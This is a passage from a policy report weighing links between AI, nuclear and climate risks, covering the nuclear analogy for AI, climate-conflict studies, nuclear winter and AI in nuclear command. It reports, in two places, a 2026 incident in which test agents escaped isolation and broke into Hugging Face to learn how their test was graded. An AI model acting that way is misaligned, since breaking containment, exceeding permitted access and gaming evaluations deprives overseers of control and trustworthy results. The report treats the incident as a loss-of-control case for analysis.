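| AI | A few developers and very many users | Seconds for a cyber attack, years for wider effects | Tests, incidents and disputed forecasts | Testing, monitoring, computer security, export controls on chips |

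An expert in counting warheads has no special insight into monsoons or the training of an AI model, a limit that the 2017 working group on climate and nuclear risks acknowledged. According to Boulton's summary, Joshua Busby, who works on climate security himself, has also cautioned that the idea loses coherence when people put too many problems into the "security box". But nuclear and biological weapons also differ in almost every respect, as the table shows, and the same disarmament institutes have worked on both for decades. Differences alone don't rule out joint work, though they make it risky to assume that what worked for one danger will work for another. The best-developed argument about this concerns AI and nuclear weapons.

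Gibbons notes that writers have compared AI with at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, and that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to be the most popular. That comparison can't settle much by itself, because it supports both international inspection and a race between rivals. In 2023 leading researchers signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN secretary-general then proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an AI version of the American regulator of nuclear power plants, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). By contrast, a US congressional commission on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first.

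AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the comparison between AI and nuclear technology fails for three reasons. AI has a great many important uses, while nuclear technology has few. A country can't build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are rare and hard to make, whereas the recipe for an AI system is information that people can copy. Even a crude nuclear weapon immediately changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually as it improves.

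The second difference matters most for policy. Non-proliferation works, to the extent that it does, because governments can track a physical material. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, and a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate their design and production. But smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips developers need. AI Frontiers instead favours modelling AI governance on the bodies that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

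In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform society and that, outside military uses, nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison. For accidents, they prefer a comparison with nuclear power, which never had an arms race because a country that built unsafe reactors would mostly hurt itself. That reasoning has limits, since Chernobyl spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe. Even so, the reactor comparison explains why a government might regulate AI strictly without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

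Their main objection is to non-proliferation, the strategy of limiting powerful AI to a few approved companies. They argue that the limits would be hard to enforce and would leave society badly prepared if they failed, and that a single leaked model could undo years of control. They prefer resilience, or strengthening the places where an attack would do damage. Email filters and secure browsers stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, and companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences whoever places the order. In their 2026 essay they estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by at most a few months, so keeping a model secret gains little time.

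They also object to putting AI catastrophe on the same scale as other risks. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war describes a future that nobody can know in advance. They think the chance that an AI system will turn catastrophically against its makers is more like the early estimates for asteroid 2024 YR4, because the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They call such a risk "speculative". Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no record of similar events and no exact model, so their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. This is a serious problem for ranking AI on a common list, but it doesn't mean the risk is small. The asteroid got a worldwide response while its chance of impact was still uncertain.

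The most thorough reply is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in which a group of forecasters argue that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked mainly at cautious ones such as hospitals and courts. Doctors didn't wait for hospitals to approve a system; in one survey, 76 per cent of them already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI company can use its own models immediately to build better ones. The forecasters expect this to lead, within two to ten years, to systems far more capable than any Narayanan and Kapoor consider.

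In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to find out how the test was graded. *AI as Normal Technology* had placed the danger mainly in the use of AI after release, but this happened before any release. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development, trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. They now think it plausible that attackers will gain an advantage over defenders. But they also see the incident as support for their view that problems will become visible early, since the agents were bad at hiding what they did and caused little serious harm.

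These concessions weaken the prediction that change will be slow, but they don't restore the nuclear analogy, because AI still has no equivalent of uranium. If anything, faster progress makes non-proliferation harder, since the restricted material keeps changing. Nuclear specialists have reached similar conclusions. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (October 2026), LaRoche and Panda argued that countries should learn to govern AI at home before attempting international frameworks, as was also true of nuclear weapons. Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company.

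The arguments above concern whether AI is like a nuclear weapon, but organisations that study AI and weapons together need only claim that AI affects nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for that claim by setting military AI aside as a separate area of concern. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, answer the specialists' complaint. They warn that existing AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, speed up escalation and amplify their mental blind spots. AI and nuclear experts have to work together on leaders' decisions in a crisis, because someone who knows only AI would not know how a president receives a warning of attack, and someone who knows only nuclear strategy might not know how the software fails. They can do this without pretending that the technologies are alike or should have the same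 treaty.

### The Trump administration's case against climate security

The last group of critics is the second Trump administration, which has the power to act on its views. It treats nuclear weapons and AI as central to national security but wants climate change out of it altogether. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) begins by criticizing strategies since the Cold War as "laundry lists" that counted almost every issue as a national interest, and argues that "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing". It limits foreign policy to core interests and holds that other countries' affairs matter to Americans only when they directly threaten those interests.

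People outside the administration share this respectable idea. One contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Experts react* welcomed the administration's strategy as a correction to decades of strategies that had avoided hard choices about priorities and resources. The Washington Times' *All about Trump's revised National Security Strategy* (2025) reports that President Biden's 2022 strategy called climate change the greatest of all shared problems. A reader could fairly ask what the armed forces were supposed to do less of as a result.

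Officials gave the same reason when they dropped climate change from the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told senators she had focused on the "most extreme and critical direct threats", TIME reported. By that test, the assessment should cover a missile aimed at an American city but not a drought that might weaken a foreign government.

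US defence officials have objected mainly that climate work falls outside the military's purpose. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote in March 2025 that his department "does not do climate change crap. We do training and warfighting", according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth says Department of Defense will no longer do 'climate change crap'*. When the Navy ended its climate programme the next month, the Pentagon's spokesman described the policy as "less woke, more warfighting", according to Axios' *From subs to bases, "climate change crap" has consequences for U.S. military* (2025). The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Should Climate Change Be a National Security Priority?* argues more calmly that generals know how to win wars but little about sustainable development, so climate duties distract them from real threats.

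A third reason, unrelated to focus, is disbelief in climate change. In a passage Waldman quotes, the strategy rejects the "disastrous 'climate change' and 'Net Zero' ideologies", which it accuses of harming Europe and subsidising America's adversaries. President Trump has called climate change a hoax. Someone who accepts climate science could still agree with the arguments about priorities and the military's purpose. But if climate change is a hoax, there is nothing to weigh against other priorities, and the administration has no need to appeal to hard choices.

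The administration and Deudney both conclude that the armed forces should not take on environmental problems, but for nearly opposite reasons. Deudney wanted to keep nationalism away from a problem that requires countries to cooperate. The administration's strategy affirms the "primacy of nations" and distrusts international bodies that might limit American sovereignty. Deudney would have moved climate change to institutions better suited to it, but the administration has been cutting climate policy in those institutions too.

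In reply, climate security analysts concede some of this. Busby (2025), who advised the government on climate, and his co-author agree that fighting climate change should not be the Pentagon's main job, and say no credible strategist ever thought it should. They want commanders to plan for the conditions in which their forces will have to operate. This is a narrower and more defensible claim than Biden's description of climate change.

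Much of their evidence is about practical details. More than 1,700 American military sites in coastal areas are or could be at risk from rising seas and extreme weather, according to Hill, and one study found two-thirds of 79 American bases in the Arctic unprepared for thawing ground and higher water. Sikorsky (2025) reports in *Climate Security and the Trump Administration* that in September 2024 alone, governments sent 26,000 soldiers in Poland, 450,000 in Vietnam and 6,000 members of the US National Guard in North Carolina to deal with storms and floods. Some of those disasters would have happened without global warming, so the numbers don't measure its effect, but they do show that extreme weather already takes up soldiers' time, regardless of how commanders label it.

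Retired officers have made the same argument from inside Republican administrations. Jim Mattis, a former Marine general and Trump's first defence secretary, said that the effects of a changing climate "impact our security situation" and promised to prepare for them, according to the World Affairs Council of Austin's *Policy Weirding*. In 2017 a Republican-controlled Congress declared climate change a "direct threat" to national security, as Senator Duckworth's office reminded the Pentagon in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Climate Readiness*. Gabbard later used almost exactly the same test, whether a threat is direct, to leave climate change out. The declaration doesn't prove that the threat is direct, but it makes the subject hard to dismiss as an invention of the political left.

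As for distraction, a former official who led the Pentagon's 2014 plan for adapting to climate change pointed out in The Hill that the Navy office responsible for climate strategy was not the one that decides how many ships to buy. The known savings are also small. The Pentagon said cancelling 91 studies on climate and other subjects would save $30 million, according to Scientific American. That is 0.06 per cent of the $50 billion in cuts a senior official had called for a few weeks earlier, although the Pentagon did not disclose what its other climate programmes cost. The administration could correctly answer that senior leaders' attention is scarcer than money, but it would then need to show that planning for floods took up much of that attention.

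The most effective reply uses the administration's own aims. In its strategy, the administration says it wants infrastructure that can withstand natural disasters, and engineers can't design a sea wall without forecasting sea levels. It also wants to prevent mass migration that destabilises countries and to hold off rivals. Hill notes that those rivals are responding to climate change: Russia has built up its Arctic coast as the ice melts, and China plans to be a "climate-adaptive society" by 2035. Busby, quoted in the Strauss Center's *Climate and the 2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), says that a strategy which ignores key threats to its own objectives "devolves into wishful thinking".

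This reply is a good argument for including climate change in plans for bases, equipment and disaster relief. It doesn't depend on the claim that warming makes nuclear war more likely, and the analysts who defend climate planning at the Pentagon mostly don't rely on that claim either. An administration could therefore do everything they ask and still reject the Council on Strategic Risks' view that climate and nuclear dangers should be treated together.

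## Does climate change make war and nuclear use more likely?

Researchers have closely studied the first step in the Council on Strategic Risks' argument, from climate change to conflict. They know much less about the later steps, from conflict to nuclear use, mainly because nuclear-armed states have rarely fought each other.

### Heat, rain and violence

Economists usually measure the effect of climate on violence by comparing a place with itself in different years. Chad is hotter than Norway and has had more wars, but it is also far poorer, so comparing the two reveals little about heat. But whether Chad has an unusually hot year is mostly luck, so if it has more violence in hot years than in cool ones, heat is a plausible cause.

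Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the influence of climate on human conflict*, pooled 60 quantitative studies. To compare places with very different climates, they measured heat in standard deviations from the local norm. A year at least one standard deviation hotter than normal occurs about once in six years. For each standard deviation of extra heat or extreme rain, they found 14 per cent more conflict between groups and 4 per cent more violence between individuals. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2014), in *Climate and Conflict*, used 55 studies and put the effect of heat at 11.3 per cent for conflict between groups and 2.4 per cent for violence between individuals. The version published in 2015 is still the most familiar statement of the case that climate affects conflict.

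The Norwegian political scientist Halvard Buhaug and 25 co-authors objected in 2014 that the pooled studies overlapped, measured very different things and were not a fair sample of the research. An average of brawls, land disputes and civil wars may not describe any of them well. The evidence is also thinnest for the most serious violence. *Association of Rising Ambient Temperatures with Increased Violence Worldwide*, a 2025 review, covers nine studies of suicide but only two of civil war. Both civil war studies found more war in hotter periods.

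Estimates of climate's effect on conflict have fallen as the evidence has grown. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) found smaller average effects in a much larger sample, though they were still statistically significant. *Climate change and conflict*, a column about that work by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, puts the sample at 80 studies and projects 4.9 to 9.8 per cent more group conflict by 2050. The 2013 paper expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by the same date. At 14 per cent per standard deviation, that would mean a rise of 28 to 56 per cent. Different assumptions about warming may explain some of that gap, but the column still understates the drop when it calls the new results "somewhat smaller".

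The best evidence that the remaining effect is real comes from places where governments made incomes depend less on the weather. After India guaranteed paid work to rural people, poor monsoons had less effect on violence in the Naxalite rebellion. In Indonesia, rainfall had less effect on violence where farmers had irrigation. If bad weather and violence rose together by coincidence, neither measure should have made a difference. A Mexican cash payment programme also weakened the effect of heat on murders, but only for about five years.

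### What eleven experts agreed on

Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, tried to settle the argument by questioning eleven of the most experienced and most cited researchers. According to participants writing in New Security Beat, the panel included Burke and Buhaug, who had been among the loudest opponents in the debate. Each expert gave a six-to-eight-hour interview, and the group then met for two days. They considered only organised armed conflict within countries because, they wrote, "drivers of suicide fundamentally differ from drivers of world wars".

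The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of conflict risk over the previous century. They also ranked 16 possible causes of conflict, placing poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence at the top and climate near the bottom. They were less certain about climate's influence than about that of any other cause.

They expected climate to matter more in future. On average, they judged that it had substantially raised the risk in 5 per cent of past conflicts, and they put the probability of it doing so at 13 per cent with about 2°C of warming and 26 per cent with about 4°C. In an article for the Center for Climate and Security, Cullen Hendrix, one of the eleven, described the rise from 5 to 26 per cent as a five-fold increase. That increase is in the estimated chance that climate substantially raises the risk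 of conflict, and the experts did not forecast five times as many wars. Individual estimates for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent, and all of them assumed that societies stay as rich or poor as they are now.

These figures are still judgements, partly by people assessing their own research. But Mach and colleagues used a much better method than the Working Group on climate and nuclear risks had two years earlier. They chose people who disagreed about the central question, asked each of them for numbers and recorded the answers separately. The result gives some support to the first step in the Council's argument, but it doesn't support the later steps because the panel left out wars between countries.

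### Drought and existing danger

If climate change is a threat multiplier, drought should do little harm in peaceful places and much more in places already close to violence. Michelini (2025) tested this in *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk*, using worldwide data from 1991 to 2015. He divided the world into grid squares and repeated the analysis for different regions, types of conflict, square sizes and lengths of time, with more than 1,300 possible combinations. He also considered 66 social, political and economic conditions that might make drought more dangerous.

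Only one of them, a place's existing risk of conflict, mattered at all consistently. In the typical result, each extra percentage point of that risk made a drought's effect on deaths 0.25 per cent larger. At that rate, a drought would raise the death toll about 10 per cent more in a district with a 50 per cent risk of conflict than in one with a 10 per cent risk. The pattern was statistically significant in only 17.7 per cent of the combinations, and at least a quarter of the estimates showed the opposite effect. Michelini calls this a modest threat-multiplier effect and concludes that drought plays a limited part in armed conflict overall. *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, likewise finds that climate change raises the risk mainly where people are vulnerable and conflict is already likely.

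A study from May 2026 found a clearer link between climate and conflict. According to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*, Tyler Bagwell and colleagues located more than 500 outbreaks of conflict between 1950 and 2023 and compared them with El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some regions and rain to others. Conflicts broke out more often during El Niño than during La Niña, its cool counterpart. The increase was mainly in regions that El Niño dries out, and the researchers found no credible effect in those it makes wetter. That contrast makes coincidence less likely, since something else that happened in El Niño years would probably have affected both.

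Study co-author Justin Mankin told Inside Climate News (*Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War*) that social, political and economic conditions are far stronger causes of conflict than climate. El Niño is also a natural cycle, so the study shows how societies respond to drought and offers only indirect evidence of what global warming will do.

Scarcity doesn't always lead to fighting. *Climate, Crops, and Postharvest Conflict* (2023) reports that a moderate El Niño reduced violence by about 3 per cent just after the harvest in exposed croplands. This is probably because armed groups had less to steal and less food to sustain their campaigns. The economist Hannes Mueller and his colleagues find that improvements in farmland can also lead to conflict, according to DW's *How climate change and food insecurity could fuel conflicts* (2026). People may fight over land they expect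 to become valuable, especially in countries that are not democracies. The locations of future droughts would therefore be a poor guide to where wars will occur.

### The dispute over Syria

Advocates of climate security have cited Syria more than any other country. In 2015 the climate scientist Colin Kelley and colleagues argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that human influence had made a drought as severe as the one from 2007 to 2010 two to three times as likely. They wrote that the drought ruined farms in the north-east and that as many as 1.5 million people moved to the outskirts of cities already crowded with Iraqi refugees. They argued that the government's neglect of these outskirts contributed to the uprising of 2011.

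Jan Selby, a British political scientist, and three colleagues challenged every part of this account in *Political Geography* in 2017. They accepted that the drought was severe but found no clear evidence that climate change had caused it. They traced the figure of 1.5 million to unreliable sources and thought 40,000 to 60,000 families, perhaps 300,000 people, was closer. Many of those families had other reasons to leave, because the government had cut fuel and fertiliser subsidies at about the same time. Selby and his colleagues also found no solid evidence that the migrants helped start the protests. Kelley's group defended its work in the same journal.

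The argument about rainfall is the easiest to resolve. Climate scientists can estimate how often such a drought would occur with and without human greenhouse gas emissions, and better records should narrow the disagreement. Whether a wetter decade would have prevented the war in Syria can't be tested directly. Historians would need to know who joined the early protests and why, and that evidence is poor. The early mass protests took place in Daraa, in the south-west, after security forces arrested and tortured teenagers over anti-government graffiti.

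A rough comparison with other countries suggests that the drought was neither enough to cause a revolt nor necessary for one. It also affected parts of Iraq and Turkey without starting the same kind of uprising there, while Tunisia, Egypt and Libya had uprisings without that drought. It may still have made Syria's uprising worse. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025) reports that some researchers link climate migration to wars such as Syria's, while others find that it mostly adds to existing tensions and leads to protest. Parthemore and Nolan were much too confident in describing Syria as a clear example. It is reasonable to cite it as a possible one, but nobody has managed to measure the drought's contribution.

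### India and Pakistan in 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water from three western ones. Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. India bombed targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought for four days.

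*Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) describes the fighting as the first large-scale air combat and missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states. People were rightly alarmed. During the fighting, Pakistan's army announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that one was taking place.

The crisis had the main elements of the Working Group's South Asian scenario: a disputed river, two nuclear arsenals and threats of war over water. But the Working Group had feared that trouble over the river would cause a conflict, and in this case the conflict damaged cooperation over the river. A terrorist attack started the crisis, and India suspended the treaty to punish Pakistan, not because either country had run short of water. The treaty had survived the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999, which fits Deudney's view that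 shared rivers can encourage restraint.

Climate change may have played a small part. In 2024 India had asked to renegotiate the treaty, citing its growing population and its need for clean energy as well as terrorism. Hydroelectric dams on the western rivers would help India cut its emissions, but Pakistan fears they would also give India more control over the water. The link to climate change therefore comes partly from efforts to slow it. Nothing suggests that India would have kept the treaty in force after Pahalgam if the glaciers had not been shrinking.

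The suspension does make the climate argument more plausible for the next crisis. The treaty required the two countries to share river-flow data and gave them a way to settle disputes. India doesn't have enough storage on the western rivers to hold them back for long, but it can change when the water arrives. Without reliable data, Pakistani officials might mistake a natural shortage during the planting season for a deliberate one. If warming makes such shortages more frequent, there will be more chances to make that mistake. Nobody has shown that this has already brought the countries closer to war.

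The record of crises between India and Pakistan is too short to show whether they are more common when the rivers run low. The two countries have had about six serious crises since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Suppose a third of those years were dry. If water made no difference, about two of the six crises should have fallen in dry years, compared with about three if a dry year doubled the chance of a crisis. A difference of one crisis is too small to tell those possibilities apart.

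Other nuclear crises give little support to the climate argument. Besides the fighting in 2025, Bunn's examples of moving towards nuclear war are Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962 and Ukraine in 2022, when American agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance of Russian nuclear use if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. None of these began over drought, food or migration. Four examples can't rule out a different kind of crisis in a hotter world, but they show that a nuclear crisis can develop without climate change as a cause.

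### Melting ice, flooded bases and reactors

Climate change can also affect nuclear forces directly. Gryazin and Marinova (2026), in *Climate change exacerbates nuclear risks in the Arctic*, explain that two-thirds of Russia's sea-based nuclear forces are in the Arctic. Russian missile submarines there have long relied on ice, and on the way sound travels beneath it, to avoid NATO forces. As the ice retreats, Russia may become less confident that these submarines would survive an attack.

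That could tempt Russia to fire early in a crisis, or lead it to guard its northern coast more heavily, which could prompt its rivals to respond. Russia is already increasing its military presence there as the ice melts, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Crown Jewel in Peril* (2026). But Russia could still retaliate with its land-based missiles, and submarines in open water are hard to find. Gryazin and Marinova themselves call geopolitical competition a main source of the growing nuclear danger in the Arctic. Finland and Sweden joined NATO because Russia invaded Ukraine, not because of melting ice.

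Even so, the Arctic is one of the better cases for a causal link. Satellites record the loss of ice, and the submarines depend on that ice because of where they operate. The uncertain part is how Russian leaders will react, which is a narrower question than whether drought in one country will eventually cause a nuclear war in another.

Extreme weather has also damaged or threatened nuclear weapons sites. Five years before the wildfire near Pantex, floodwater covered about a third of Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, where US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, has its headquarters. The command kept working. Such disasters cost money and interrupt training and maintenance, but neither event seems to have made nuclear war more likely.

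Nuclear power plants are vulnerable in a different way because they need electricity and cooling water at all times, even after shutdown, when the reactor still produces heat. Hot summers have repeatedly forced French plants to reduce their output, mostly to avoid overheating the rivers they use. These reductions make the grid harder to run but are usually not a safety emergency. A storm or flood that knocked out both outside power and backup generators would be much more serious.

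War is currently the more urgent danger to reactors. In November 2026, nuclear regulators representing 38 countries warned that Russian attacks on Ukraine's power system were raising the risk of a nuclear accident there, according to The Moscow Times' *Risk of Nuclear Accident in Ukraine Increasing This Winter* (2026). A storm could also cut off a plant's power, so better backup systems would protect against both dangers, whether or not storms cause wars.

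### How nuclear war could change the climate

Nuclear war could also affect the climate. Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires, and the heat could carry soot high into the atmosphere. Soot in the lower atmosphere mostly falls or washes out within weeks, but in the stratosphere, the dry layer above, it can stay for years. There it would block sunlight, cool the surface and reduce rainfall, and crops would fail in countries far from the war.

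Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. They combined models of climate, crops and fisheries, and assumed that countries would stop trading food. In their smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, which put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. By the end of the second year, about 255 million people would not have enough food to survive. Using 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each would produce 37 million tonnes of soot and leave about 2 billion people without enough food to survive. A war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion.

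The estimated death toll depends heavily on the study's assumptions. India and Pakistan together have roughly 350 warheads, and the case with 2 billion deaths assumes they use most of these, at yields larger than many of their weapons probably have. The toll could also be lower if governments kept some food trade going or found substitutes for failed crops. But even in the smallest war in the study, famine would kill far more people than the explosions.

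The most disputed question is how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled an exchange of 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Supporters of the nuclear winter theory replied that a dense South Asian city would contain more flammable material than the group had assumed. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) accurately describes scientists as divided.

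The National Academies wrote *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) after Congress asked for an independent review. The committee proposed four wars for future researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than exist today, and that some had assumed countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half was more likely. The committee did not run its own models or estimate deaths. It also left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its instructions.

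The National Academies committee accepted the basic mechanism but found large gaps at nearly every stage. Modern buildings may burn differently from those of the 1940s. Nobody knows how well rubble burns, how much soot it gives off or how quickly rain would remove the soot. The later stages depend on how farmers, markets and governments would respond to a shock that none of them has experienced. Because these uncertainties accumulate, the committee concluded that researchers can't calculate precise consequences for any particular war. That is a reason to distrust any single death toll, but not to assume that the true figure is low.

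Nuclear winter would be a sudden cooling that lasts for years, whereas global warming is slow and lasts for centuries. BASIC's "double catastrophe" would therefore do harm mainly through food shortages, if the cooling came after heat and drought had emptied grain stores.

### Why past data may not settle the question

Most statistical studies compare ordinary years with unusually hot or dry ones. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, a 2024 review, notes this focus on short-term variation and calls for more attention to long-term change. Studies of single bad years can overstate the effect of long-term change on conflict, because people have little time to prepare for a sudden drought but over decades can plant different crops, build irrigation or move. They can also understate it, because savings and stored grain can get people through one bad harvest but would run out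 if bad harvests became normal.

Even a perfect study of past droughts in South Asia could miss the most important change, the loss of water as the region's glaciers shrink. Melting may increase the flow of rivers for a while, but later in the century it could leave far less water for about 2 billion people, according to an analyst quoted by DW. No year on record resembles that, because past dry years happened while the region still had large glaciers to feed its rivers.

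Busby, in *Climate Security*, calls this the end of "stationarity", the relative stability of the climate in which people developed farming and cities. Societies change too, and he cites research in which the conditions that explained political instability from 1995 to 2004 did not explain the Arab Spring a few years later. If the relationship between such conditions and instability can change within a decade, projecting it to 2050 is risky.

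This gives advocates of the climate argument an excuse to discount weak results from the past, since they can say the future will be worse. It also gives sceptics an excuse to dismiss any warning about the future, since nobody can test it. Busby quotes the Norwegian scholar Nils Petter Gleditsch, who complained that unless somebody gives a date, a prediction of future water wars is no more testable than the claim that the end of the world is near.

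In 2009 Marshall Burke and four colleagues projected that by 2030 warming would increase African civil conflict by 54 per cent. Busby suggests comparing such forecasts with what happened, which researchers will soon be able to do. This test will be less decisive than it sounds, because the forecast was about what warming would add, while the number of wars in 2030 will also depend on coups, jihadist movements and foreign intervention. A rise of 54 per cent could therefore happen for reasons unrelated to the climate, and warming could have added to conflict even if the total fell. A fairer test would also check whether the extra conflict appeared in the places and years with the most unusual heat.

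### How strong each link is

| Link | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hot or dry years cause more conflict within countries | Pooled studies, an expert panel and detailed conflict records | Good evidence for a small average effect, mostly in places already at risk |
| Long-term warming causes more conflict within countries | Projections and expert judgement | Plausible, but of very uncertain size |
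| Climate stress causes crises between nuclear-armed states | A few cases, mainly the Indus | Weak; too few crises for a statistical test |
| Such crises can end in nuclear use | Close calls since 1961 | Strong that the danger exists, weak on how likely it is |
| Melting ice makes nuclear forces less secure in the Arctic | Ice records and military geography | Fairly strong on the physical change, uncertain on how leaders will respond |
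| Extreme weather disrupts weapons sites and power plants | Recorded fires, floods and shutdowns | Strong on the disruption, weak on any connection with war |
| Nuclear war causes cooling and famine | Physics, climate models and crop models | Strong on the mechanism, weak on the scale |

A rough calculation shows how much the weak links could still matter. Bunn points out that even a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of nuclear war comes to about 9.5 per cent over a century. Suppose warming increases conflict within countries by 10 per cent, about the top of the 2024 range, and a quarter of the nuclear danger comes from crises that grow out of such conflict, as the crisis of 2025 grew out of the one in Kashmir. The annual risk would then rise from 0.1 to 0.1025 per cent, and the risk over the century from 9.5 to about 9.7 per cent. If such a war caused 255 million to 2 billion famine deaths, the increase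 over the century would amount to about 600,000 to 4.5 million expected deaths. Both assumptions are guesses, and researchers could not detect an increase that small in any record of past wars.

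## Does AI raise nuclear and biological risk, and what ties it to climate change?

As far as outsiders can tell, armed forces have so far given AI only a limited role in nuclear command. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) thinks they use it mainly for support jobs such as maintenance and monitoring, according to The News International (2026). But the Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command and control to a network that would use AI to sort data from all the US armed forces and speed up commanders' decisions. This connection is one of the five priorities of its Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

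AI can affect nuclear risk even when it is not part of a nuclear weapon. SIPRI (2025) attributes this to "entanglement", the use of the same satellites, missiles and bases for nuclear and conventional war. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If a country used AI to hack an early-warning satellite to blind its enemy's conventional forces, the enemy might conclude that it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent.

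Conventional forces already rely on AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe an American army corps in which 20 people using a system called Maven found targets about as well as a unit of more than 2,000 had during the Iraq war. The United States used Maven extensively in its 2026 war against Iran.

### How a crisis could go wrong

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. Better software might give a president more time to think by detecting a launch or dismissing a false alarm a minute earlier. But rivals can use the same technology to attack faster, and a president who believes an AI-guided strike could destroy the command system within minutes loses that extra time.

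The clearest benefit would be fewer false alarms, but how much that helps depends on how people respond to the ones that remain. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years and officers would wrongly act on 1 per cent of them, causing one mistaken launch every 1,000 years on average. Now suppose AI cuts false alarms to one a century, but officers come to trust the system so much that they would act on 20 per cent. Mistaken launches would then be twice as frequent, at one every 500 years. These numbers are invented, but the effect is plausible. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people over-relied on automation more when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

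Kahn and colleagues also tested future officers for this habit, called automation bias. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. A group of 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries had taken the same test. On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the other group did so in 9 per cent. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

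Both groups rejected correct AI advice much more often, in about 45 per cent of trials. Some of them may have been confident in their own answers, but rejecting good advice can kill people too. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's combat system had, according to Kahn and colleagues, correctly identified it as civilian. The results are mildly reassuring about military training. However, the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar, and sorting pictures for course credit is very different from deciding whether missiles are on their way.

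*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns, as the Future of Life Institute does, that AI could expose hidden missiles and submarines, but the odds still favour the side that hides. If a country has ten hidden launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 35 per cent. The attacker would need a 99 per cent chance against each launcher to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. This calculation assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others, which would be wrong if a single breakthrough defeated one type of camouflage everywhere. The country hiding the launchers might also panic long before tracking became that good, and give junior commanders permission to fire. But inspectors could also use the same satellite analysis to check whether countries were obeying an arms treaty.

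AI is already good at breaking into computers, as OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face. Nuclear command networks are much better protected, and defenders can use AI to find their own weak points first. The greater danger may come from ordinary spying, because a government that discovers a rival's software in its warning network during a crisis can't tell whether the rival wants to read its messages or block them.

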